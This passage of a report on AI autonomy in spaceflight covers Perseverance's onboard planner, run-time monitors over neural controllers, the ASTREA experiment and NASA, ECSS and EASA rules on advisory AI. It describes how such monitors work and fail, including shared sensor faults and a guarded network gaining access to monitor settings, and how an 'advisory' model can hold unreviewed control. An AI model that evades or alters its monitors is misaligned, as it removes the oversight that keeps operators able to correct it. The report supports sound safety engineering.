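| Later, with the last features in place by May 2024 | Reorder activities within set limits, add optional ones and extend drives |

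The three trials took place between May and July 2023. In August, operators rehearsed with the planner on a full test rover on Earth. More than 150 people attended training, and a planner expert worked with the daily operations team for about six months after the change.

JPL also agreed in advance on reasons to go back to the old method, including planning shifts that stayed too long, gaps in command checking and odd behaviour in the heating. This was wise, because a team that has spent years building a system may find it hard to admit that it is not working.

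### What the rover gained

By December 2025, the planner had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 sols and carried out over 12,000 activities scientists and engineers had requested. In *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) reports that the rover revised its schedule an average of 16 times a day. That is about 28 revisions for each plan people sent. If a person on Earth had needed to approve each revision, the rover would have spent most of the day waiting.

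*First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, October 2026) reported a paper's finding that the planner had raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. Gaines credits the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in its first year, including up to 75 metres in a single drive.

These gains are plausible, since the planner uses time and energy that would otherwise go to waste. The exact percentage is harder to trust, because the mission never ran a second rover without the planner for comparison. The terrain, science goals and team size all changed over those years, and most of the detailed evidence comes from people who built or operate the planner.

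The safety record is perhaps more impressive. In the first year, flaws in the planner's software led to five anomaly reports. The rover lost an activity in two of these cases, in one of them because the planner rejected an entire plan file. Waldram, who counts problems anywhere in the new system, including the ground tools, lists 25 of the mission's 159 reports through March 2025. None forced the team to return to the old method. The developers' totals do not show how often lower-level protections stopped the planner from doing something harmful, so it is unclear how much of the safety record is due to the planner itself.

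### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Perseverance's planner follows a fairly simple algorithm, so engineers could prove that it always finishes. A neural network is much harder to analyse. Run-time assurance lets engineers use such software without having to trust all of it, because a simple, verified monitor overrides the complex controller before it leaves safe limits.

Take a 500-kilogram satellite that inspects another satellite and must stay at least 100 metres away. A neural network steers it, because the network is good at finding useful viewing angles with little fuel. Every second, the monitor goes through these steps:

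1. Measure the distance to the other satellite and the closing speed.
2. Read the thruster command that the network proposes.
3. Calculate where the satellite would stop if it carried out the command and then braked as hard as it could.
4. If it would stop outside 100 metres, pass the command to the thrusters.
5. If not, discard the command and give control to a simple backup program, which brakes and moves the satellite away.

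The monitor has to act well before the satellite reaches 100 metres. A one-newton thruster slows this satellite by 0.002 metres per second each second, so from a closing speed of v, braking takes v²/0.004 metres. The monitor also has to allow for the distance covered before the thruster starts, here five seconds, and for errors in the measured distance, here 8 metres:

| Closing speed | Braking distance | Distance during the delay | Measurement error | Backup takes over at |
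|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 8 m | 111 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 10 m | 1 m | 8 m | 119 m |
| 0.4 m/s | 40 m | 2 m | 8 m | 150 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 160 m | 4 m | 8 m | 272 m |

This treats the approach as a straight line, whereas a real monitor would have to account for how two orbiting satellites drift relative to each other. In either case, the engineers have to show that the sensors, the monitor, the backup program and the thruster work, but they do not have to predict everything the network might do.

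The monitor is also easier to test because it is simple. For autonomous critical functions, NASA calls for tests that cover 100% of the safety-critical code and show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Engineers can do this for a monitor with a few dozen lines of code. The same test would reveal little about a neural network, because its behaviour depends mostly on learned numbers rather than branches in its code.

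Spacecraft already use parts of this design. Perseverance's slip limit is a simple monitor that halts a drive, whatever route the navigation software has chosen. The monitors beneath the Onboard Planner do a similar job for power and temperature. SAGES, which drafts trajectories for flights near another spacecraft, adds some evidence from simulation, where its optimiser made most of the neural network's unsafe drafts safe. However, that optimiser corrects a plan before the flight, while a run-time monitor has to respond to what the spacecraft is doing. These cases are good evidence that simple limits are practical on spacecraft, but they do not show how well a monitor would control a neural network flying close to another satellite.

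### When the monitor is wrong

The inspection satellite's safety depends on the accuracy of the numbers in its monitor. If a partly blocked thruster gives half its normal force, braking from 0.4 metres per second takes 80 metres instead of 40. The backup would still take over at 150 metres, but the satellite would stop only 68 metres from the target.

If the monitor and the network share a sensor, a fault in that sensor could make both fail together. Suppose the sensor adds 60 metres to every distance. When the monitor reads 150 metres, the satellite is at 90 metres, already inside the forbidden zone. A second sensor of a different type would help more than a second copy of the monitor.

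Backup safety software can also make things worse. Hitomi's emergency thruster firings sped up its spin, and Mars Global Surveyor's fault protection put the orbiter in an orientation that overheated a battery. Neither was an AI failure, but an AI-controlled spacecraft that relied on the same software would have had the same weakness.

The satellite's monitor also enforces only the limit that engineers set. It would let the network inspect the wrong satellite from 101 metres. It would also let the network waste propellant, unless the monitor reserved enough for the backup to brake.

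A monitor can also be too cautious. When a limit keeps stopping the work, as Perseverance's slip limits did in 2024, people have a good reason to loosen it and may loosen it too far. Operators should therefore control changes to a monitor's settings as strictly as changes to flight rules. The network that the monitor guards should have no access to those settings.

### A language model tunes a controller in orbit

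In September 2025, a language model helped manage the temperature of a computer mounted outside the ISS. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes the experiment, which Thales Alenia Space, a European satellite manufacturer, ran on its own equipment. The language model had no control over the station's cooling.

ASTREA has two parts. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, changes the speed of 15 processor cores or switches them off. It aims to keep the cores as busy as possible without any sensor going above 57°C. A small language model reviews summaries of the controller's performance and adjusts one number, α. The higher α is, the more often the controller tries unfamiliar actions instead of repeating what has worked.

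The language model can choose a high, medium or low range for α, keep the current value or reset it to 0.2. Across the three ranges, α stays between 0.05 and 0.8. The controller checks for a new value at every step and applies it immediately, without a person approving the choice.

Mousist compared this arrangement with the same controller adjusting α by its standard method. The table gives averages, with the standard method first in each pair:

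| Test | Times too hot | Steps before getting too hot | Processor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground, 24 hours | 89 → 51 | 135 → 142 | 16% → 16% |
| In orbit, reviewed every 15 minutes | 66 → 82 | 450 → 364 | 40% → 23% |
| In orbit, reviewed every 90 minutes | 66 → 22 | 450 → 1,555 | 40% → 48% |

The language model made things worse in orbit when it reviewed the controller every 15 minutes. The station passes from sunlight to shadow and back every 90 minutes, and the model sometimes took eight minutes to answer. A new setting could therefore be based on data up to 23 minutes old, about a quarter of an orbit, and a setting that suited sunlight could arrive when the station was in shadow.

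With 90-minute reviews, the model used data from one orbit to choose a setting for the next. Because the orbits are much alike, the advice was still useful when it arrived. An operator could further reduce the risk of outdated settings by having ordinary software discard any that arrive too late.

The results varied a lot from run to run, so the increase from 66 to 82 could well be chance. The fall to 22 is stronger evidence, but it does not show that the task needed a language model. The model's instructions already contained numerical rules, such as lowering α when the controller ran for more than 60 steps. A short conventional program could probably have applied similar rules in less than a second, but Mousist did not test one.

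Mousist describes the model's settings as recommendations and says that the controller keeps its "operational independence". This is true in that the model never chooses a processor speed. But the controller cannot judge or refuse a new α, and no person is involved. The model therefore has indirect control over the speed, much as someone who sets a thermostat controls the heating.

ASTREA therefore fails the first part of the three-part test for advice, because its output takes effect without a separate authorised act. It has delegated authority over one setting, within a fixed range. That seems reasonable for an experiment on a payload computer. Calling the same arrangement "advisory" would be less reasonable on a system that keeps a crew alive, because the label might lead a safety reviewer to skip reviewing the arrangement.

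The effects of tuning can also outlast the setting. If a controller continues to learn as it runs, a bad α may cause it to learn bad behavior that resetting α would not remove. To undo the model's influence, an operator would need saved copies of the controller and a way to restore an earlier one.

### How far should authority widen?

Halliwell made a case for AI-run satellite constellations in August 2026. The most persuasive reason for them is probably the amount of work human approval would take. If each of 1,000 satellites revised its schedule as often as Perseverance does, people would have to approve 16,000 revisions a day. At one minute each, that would fill 33 eight-hour shifts, and a minute is hardly enough for a proper check. Requiring approval for every revision would lead to either a huge staff or many careless approvals.

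A constellation can also usually survive the loss of one satellite, whereas Perseverance has no replacement. This is a good argument for letting software handle a constellation's routine schedules, but a weaker one for letting it move the satellites without limits. If all 1,000 satellites run the same software, one mistake could affect all of them on the same day. A bad burn could also endanger satellites that belong to other operators, who have not agreed to the risk.

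Di and colleagues, who developed the SpaceHMchat assistant, suggest that AI could receive authority once models surpass people and responsibility is settled. Responsibility needs to be settled first, because otherwise nobody may have a clear duty to limit the AI's authority or withdraw it.

Outperforming people is a less useful condition for giving software authority. Perseverance's planner isn't better than human planners in general, and its operators call it "dumb". It received authority because it is on Mars, knows the battery's actual charge and can do little harm within its limits. A more capable system might deserve less authority if its mistakes were rarer but harder to contain. A model that diagnosed faults better than people on average could still fail on a new fault that an experienced engineer would recognise as strange.

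There is reason for caution even when AI works well. Hazelrig and colleagues strongly support the planner, but they report that its new kinds of failure can unsettle experienced operators, who find them less familiar and harder to fix than a simple command error. The operators feel helpless and tolerate this only because the benefits are large. The mission also still had three different power models that nobody had reconciled, and workarounds in the heating software sometimes made it look to users as if the rover did not "obey the laws of physics".

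Taking authority back from the software can also become harder. Perseverance's team still needs the old method when the rover is in safe mode or receiving new flight software. Waldram explains that the team wanted to avoid switching routinely between the two methods because people must train for both and may confuse them. But if a mission stops practising the old method, it may have little practical ability to withdraw the software's authority in an emergency.

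Requiring human approval for every action also has drawbacks. A rover that waits for instructions does less science, and a satellite that waits for approval may be hit by debris. It is better to weigh the risks of each action separately, because a good reason to let software move a scheduled photograph by an hour may not justify letting it fire a thruster.

For the debris warning with forty minutes' notice, an operator could first run the software in shadow mode, where it chooses a burn but cannot command one. People would compare its choices with their own, including in simulations with bad tracking data. The operator could then let the software command one of three burns preapproved by the team, but only when the risk exceeded a set level and the team had no time to respond. A separate monitor would block a second burn until a person had reviewed the first.

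The team could extend this authority if the results were good, as JPL did when it let the planner reorder activities. The team should also practise a few short-notice burns by hand each year, so it can take the job back if the software starts to choose badly.

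## What do the rules require of advisory software, and who answers for its errors?

Under NASA's rules, software that only recommends a burn isn't exempt from safety review just because a person makes the decision. It may still get much less scrutiny than software that can fire a thruster, because its owner can point to that person's role.

### Can advice be safety-critical?

NASA uses "safety-critical" for anything that could lead to severe injury, major damage or mission failure, so the term applies to uncrewed spacecraft too. Under NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), software is safety-critical if it meets any one of five criteria. Four cover software that controls a safety-critical function, controls or mitigates a hazard, limits the damage, or detects, reports and corrects a dangerous state. The other more broadly covers any software that "causes or contributes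 to" a hazardous condition. A wrong recommendation can contribute to a hazard even if the software that produced it isn't connected to the spacecraft.

NASA's *SWE-205*, the page on this decision in the agency's software handbook, has 28 questions to help engineers find software that could cause a hazard. They include whether the software processes or displays "data used to make safety-critical decisions" and whether it performs analysis that affects hazardous operations, including manual ones. NASA also lists mission operations support systems among the places where safety-critical software can be found. An appendix to the standard lists causes of hazards that an AI adviser could easily produce, such as misleading information, out-of-date data and a miscalculated command.

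Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the matter. Engineers have to trace the software to a particular hazard in the mission's hazard analysis, a study of what could do harm and how to prevent it. They should also consider any independent protection, which can be another program, a piece of hardware or an administrative measure such as a second review. The same tool can therefore be safety-critical in one control room and not in another. For three kinds of tool, the criteria might work out like this:

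| Tool | Probably not safety-critical if | Probably safety-critical if |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Controllers use it for background and take procedures from the approved library | A crew relies on it to find the right procedure during an ammonia leak |
| Anomaly diagnosis | Separate alarms still cover every known hazard | The team has dropped the old alarms and relies on it to notice an overheating battery |
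| Recommended burn | Controllers also calculate the burn with other software and other tracking data | The manager has nothing else to judge it by |

A diagnosis tool that only raises an alarm does not meet the criterion about detecting, reporting and correcting a dangerous state, because it does not correct the state. But if a flight rule requires the crew to evacuate when the alarm sounds, the tool meets a different criterion, because the alarm helps control the hazard.

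The burn is the hardest case because an operator could argue that the manager's approval is an administrative protection. But NASA asks for independent protection, and a manager who checks the burn against the AI's own plot is hardly independent of the AI. The standard has no measure of a reviewer's independence, so judging it depends largely on how honestly the project describes its reviews.

Projects have a strong incentive to describe their advisory software favorably, because safety-critical software must meet extra requirements. NASA's *SWE-023* requires the project manager to apply the standard's additional requirements to such software, along with design rules such as those in SWE-134. Tests must cover all of the safety-critical code, and each component's cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, must be 15 or lower. Developers who can't meet these two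 requirements must provide a risk assessment that explains why.

These requirements suit conventional code much better than language models. *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, another page of NASA's handbook, acknowledges that traditional code coverage does not apply to AI and that nobody can yet prove AI fit for safety-critical roles. A project team that wants a language model in its control room therefore has a reason to classify the model as not safety-critical. NASA requires the project manager to decide this with the safety organisation, which should help because the safety staff have less reason to want the tool.

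### What is binding and what is advice?

NASA's software engineering requirements create the duty to decide whether each piece of software is safety-critical. The current version (NASA, 2022) expires in March 2027, so the rules may soon change. They apply to AI as they do to other software. The safety standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It binds JPL and other contractors only as far as their contracts specify, and it does not bind a private satellite operator with no NASA contract.

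NASA's AI-specific guidance is mostly advice. The handbook page on AI covers language models and agents as well as older kinds of machine learning. It recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses "until Agency policy evolves", unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its purpose). It also recommends approval gates for an agent's actions and rules for when a model should decline to answer.

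NASA seems to have no binding policy on AI advice in flight operations. Its formal directive *Policy on Use of Authentic, Human-created and Artificial Intelligence-Generated Media* (2025) concerns published material and was set to expire on 15 September 2026. NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (February 2026) made the general case for assuring AI systematically but set no new requirement.

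European guidance is also voluntary. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) acknowledges that engineers cannot verify machine learning for critical uses with the existing ECSS requirements, which suit deterministic software. ECSS offers the handbook as a first step and leaves each project to define its own standards in the meantime.

ECSS sorts software into four criticality categories, from A, the most critical, to D. If an operator judges that a collision would be catastrophic, software that helps to prevent one belongs in category A. It drops to category B if hardware, other software or an operational procedure would compensate for its failure. The manager's review of a recommended burn could be such a procedure. The distinction matters because ECSS intends the handbook only for categories B to D.

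If a second program provides the protection, ECSS puts that program in category A, which has the strictest requirements, but there is no equivalent category for a person who provides the protection by following a procedure. The procedure has to meet conditions in two other ECSS standards, but the categories do not depend on how many mistakes the person catches. An operator might therefore lower the AI's category by relying on a review that catches very few mistakes.

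ECSS calls the rules, checks and backups around a machine-learning model a "safety cage", and a human veto is one possible part of it. ECSS suggests a veto when the risk is high and there is no other safeguard, or when people have limited trust in the model. Another possible part is a conventional calculation to compare with the model's output, and one of the handbook's examples is a burn that keeps a satellite in its orbit. ECSS also advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". An operator who followed this advice would not count a second language model's review of the burn as a safeguard.

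### How aviation classifies AI

EASA, the European aviation regulator, sorts AI by its relationship with the person using it. EASA (2026) described four levels to Asian and Pacific regulators in September:

| Level | What the AI does | A spaceflight equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting old telemetry for an archive |
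| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | A document search or a recommended burn |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A burn that goes ahead unless the manager vetoes it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Perseverance's Onboard Planner |

The law on these levels is not yet settled. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue of its guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time, and took comments until 12 August. EASA proposed its first rules on AI in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal.

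Level 1 is broad, so EASA subdivides it. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Level 1A is assistance in general and Level 1B is assistance with decisions. But a 1B tool might recommend a burn or the order of tomorrow's photographs, so the level still doesn't indicate how much harm a mistake could do.

EASA also has a test for AI tools used by aviation organisations that would probably be more useful in mission control. The test is whether someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output. If so, the tool may not need formal qualification. If people rely on unverified output in safety-related work, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Under this test, an operator who says that a person checks every burn would have to show that the check is complete and independent. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators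 ask whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

Spaceflight has no close counterpart to EASA, an outside body that approves such tools. NASA largely sets and enforces the rules for its own missions, while ECSS standards usually bind a company through its contracts. The airline group Lufthansa has studied a language-model troubleshooting assistant with EASA under a formal partnership. A satellite company that installed a similar tool might never have to show it to a regulator.

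In other respects, spaceflight has gone further than aviation. EASA has only recently drafted guidance on advanced automation, but spacecraft have long had to operate autonomously, and NASA requires crewed spacecraft to be able to maintain their vital functions without help from Earth.

Regulators also disagree about what to call these systems. EASA refers to cooperation and collaboration between people and AI. The FAA wants designers to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant", because they can mislead people about what the system can do. This advice seems sensible for a control room, where a controller who thinks of the AI as a colleague may assume it shares responsibility for a burn.

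### Who answers for a bad burn?

Suppose an AI uses an out-of-date tracking file and recommends a burn that moves a satellite towards the debris instead of away from it. A controller approves the burn and the satellite is destroyed. At least four parties could be accountable:

- The controller released the command. How much blame that deserves depends on whether the procedure called for a comparison with current tracking data, and whether there was time to make one.
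- The flight director or spacecraft operations manager is responsible for the operation as a whole, including a decision to leave one controller alone with the AI's recommendations.
- The tool's owner let the AI use an old file without a warning. At NASA this would usually be the project manager, whom the safety standard makes "responsible and accountable" for the safe conduct of the project.
- The supplier may have sold a model with a known fault, or changed it without telling anyone.

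NASA's rules make it hard for a project to blame the supplier for errors in commercial software. The project must verify the software as thoroughly as it would verify similar software of its own, and it must have a plan to keep checking whether defects reported by the supplier affect the project. These requirements are hard to meet for a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier could change the model between one shift and the next.

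The FAA divides responsibility similarly for aircraft. The manufacturer has to provide a system that performs its intended function, and the pilot has to fly safely with it. The FAA also wants a single integrator to take responsibility for the entire aircraft system, including ground stations and services from other companies. The same rule would help a satellite operator that combines one company's control software with another's language model, since each supplier could otherwise blame the other.

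Accountability inside a team is separate from legal liability. If a satellite hits another country's satellite, the 1972 Liability Convention makes the launching state liable only if the damage was due to its fault or the fault of people it is responsible for. It is unclear what would count as fault when a controller reasonably followed bad advice from an AI.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs blame that would otherwise reach the technology and the organisation behind it.

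One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made a serious mistake when they cut back the emergency cooling water, but the panel had misled them into believing that the valve was shut.

The same pattern could easily occur in mission control. If a hurried controller approves a bad recommendation, the log will contain the controller's name, but probably not the names of the manager who doubled the number of satellites or the person who cancelled the second source of tracking data.

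The case for a named approver is that when responsibility is shared, often nobody checks. If the log records only that "the team" approved a burn, each controller can assume that someone else looked at it. A named person also has clear authority to refuse, and can explain the decision afterwards. Kevin Murphy, listed in NASA's *AI Inventory* as the agency's acting chief AI officer, similarly told TechTarget that humans have the final say where there is little margin for error, and that AI "cannot be held responsible for safety".

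An AI can't answer for a lost satellite, as Murphy argues, but that doesn't mean the last person to approve the command should answer for it alone. Mosier and colleagues' experiment with pilots suggests that making a named person accountable doesn't reliably make them more careful.

Investigators and courts sometimes look beyond the operator. After the loss of Mars Global Surveyor, NASA's review board faulted the procedures rather than the team that followed them. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at Skyguide, which employed the air traffic controller in the Überlingen collision, of negligent homicide. By then, the controller had been dead for three years, killed by a man who had lost his family in the collision.

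Naming an approver is useful if the operator also names the people who set the conditions for the approval. For each kind of recommendation, the records could identify who owns the tool, who decided how long a review should take, and who accepted the risk of a shorter one. The approver should also be able to record that no independent check was possible. With forty minutes' notice, "approved without a second calculation" would be more accurate than "approved", and managers could count how often it appears.

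### Testing whether a tool is still advisory

An operator has to measure whether people still judge the AI's advice, because rules and job titles can't show it. The share of recommendations that people accept is one of the least informative measures, though it is the most obvious. Suppose an AI makes 500 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A perfect reviewer accepts 490 of them, or 98%. A reviewer who catches half the mistakes accepts 99%, and one who approves everything accepts 100%. A rise of one or two percentage points could mean that reviewers have stopped catching mistakes, or only that the AI is making fewer.

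A high override rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. In a 2006 review of studies, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Doctors who dismiss that many may be right to reject a poor tool's advice, or they may have stopped reading the alerts.

Planted errors are more revealing because the operator knows the right answer. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. A satellite team could plant mistaken burns in simulations. It could also plant them in live work if the release system secretly marked each one and refused to send it, but live tests would be riskier and would take up time that controllers may need for real problems.

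Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If they catch 16 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. A small team might need a year of simulations to plant 100 errors, so one bad month is weak evidence that its reviewers are catching fewer.

Planting errors too often would make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A controller who expects a mistake in one burn out of ten will probably look harder than one who has not seen a mistake in months.

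Review times help to interpret the results. If the typical review falls from six minutes to two and the catch rate stays the same, the controllers have probably just become quicker. If both fall, they are probably approving burns from habit.

Running the AI alongside the existing process in a trial can show how much it influences decisions. Suppose managers choose the same burn as the AI in 35 of 50 cases when they can't see its recommendations, and in 48 of 50 similar cases when they can. The AI has then probably changed about 13 decisions, and the team can examine those cases to find out whether the changes were improvements. To keep measuring the AI's influence after the trial, the team could hide the recommendation in a random tenth of decisions that allow plenty of time.

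Drills without the tool check whether people could still manage if they had to refuse its advice or switch it off. The FAA encourages pilots to keep up their manual flying for a similar reason. A flight control team could work through a simulated debris warning with the AI unavailable, then compare the time taken and the quality of the burn with the previous year's results.

Few of these tests have a documented record in spaceflight as tests of AI advice:

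| Test | Documented in spaceflight | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Trial beside the existing process | Partly: AISHGO's developers planned one for their clock-fault predictor | |
| Planted errors | Flight controllers rehearse failures, but apparently not wrong AI advice | Airport security |
| Acceptance and override rates | NASA recommends measuring overrides, but seems to have published no results | Medicine |
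| Review times | NASA recommends measuring time on task, again apparently without published results | Laboratory studies of automation |
| Drills without the tool | Perseverance's team still uses its old planning method at times, but not as a test | Aviation |

Before introducing the tool, an operator should decide which results would restrict its use, as JPL did when it agreed in advance on reasons for abandoning Perseverance's new planner. For example, if reviewers caught fewer than 60 of 100 planted errors, the AI might have to show only tracking data and simulations until the team found out why. The team should repeat the tests after every model update. It should not use the scores to discipline individual controllers, because they could improve their results by rejecting anything unusual, including good burns.
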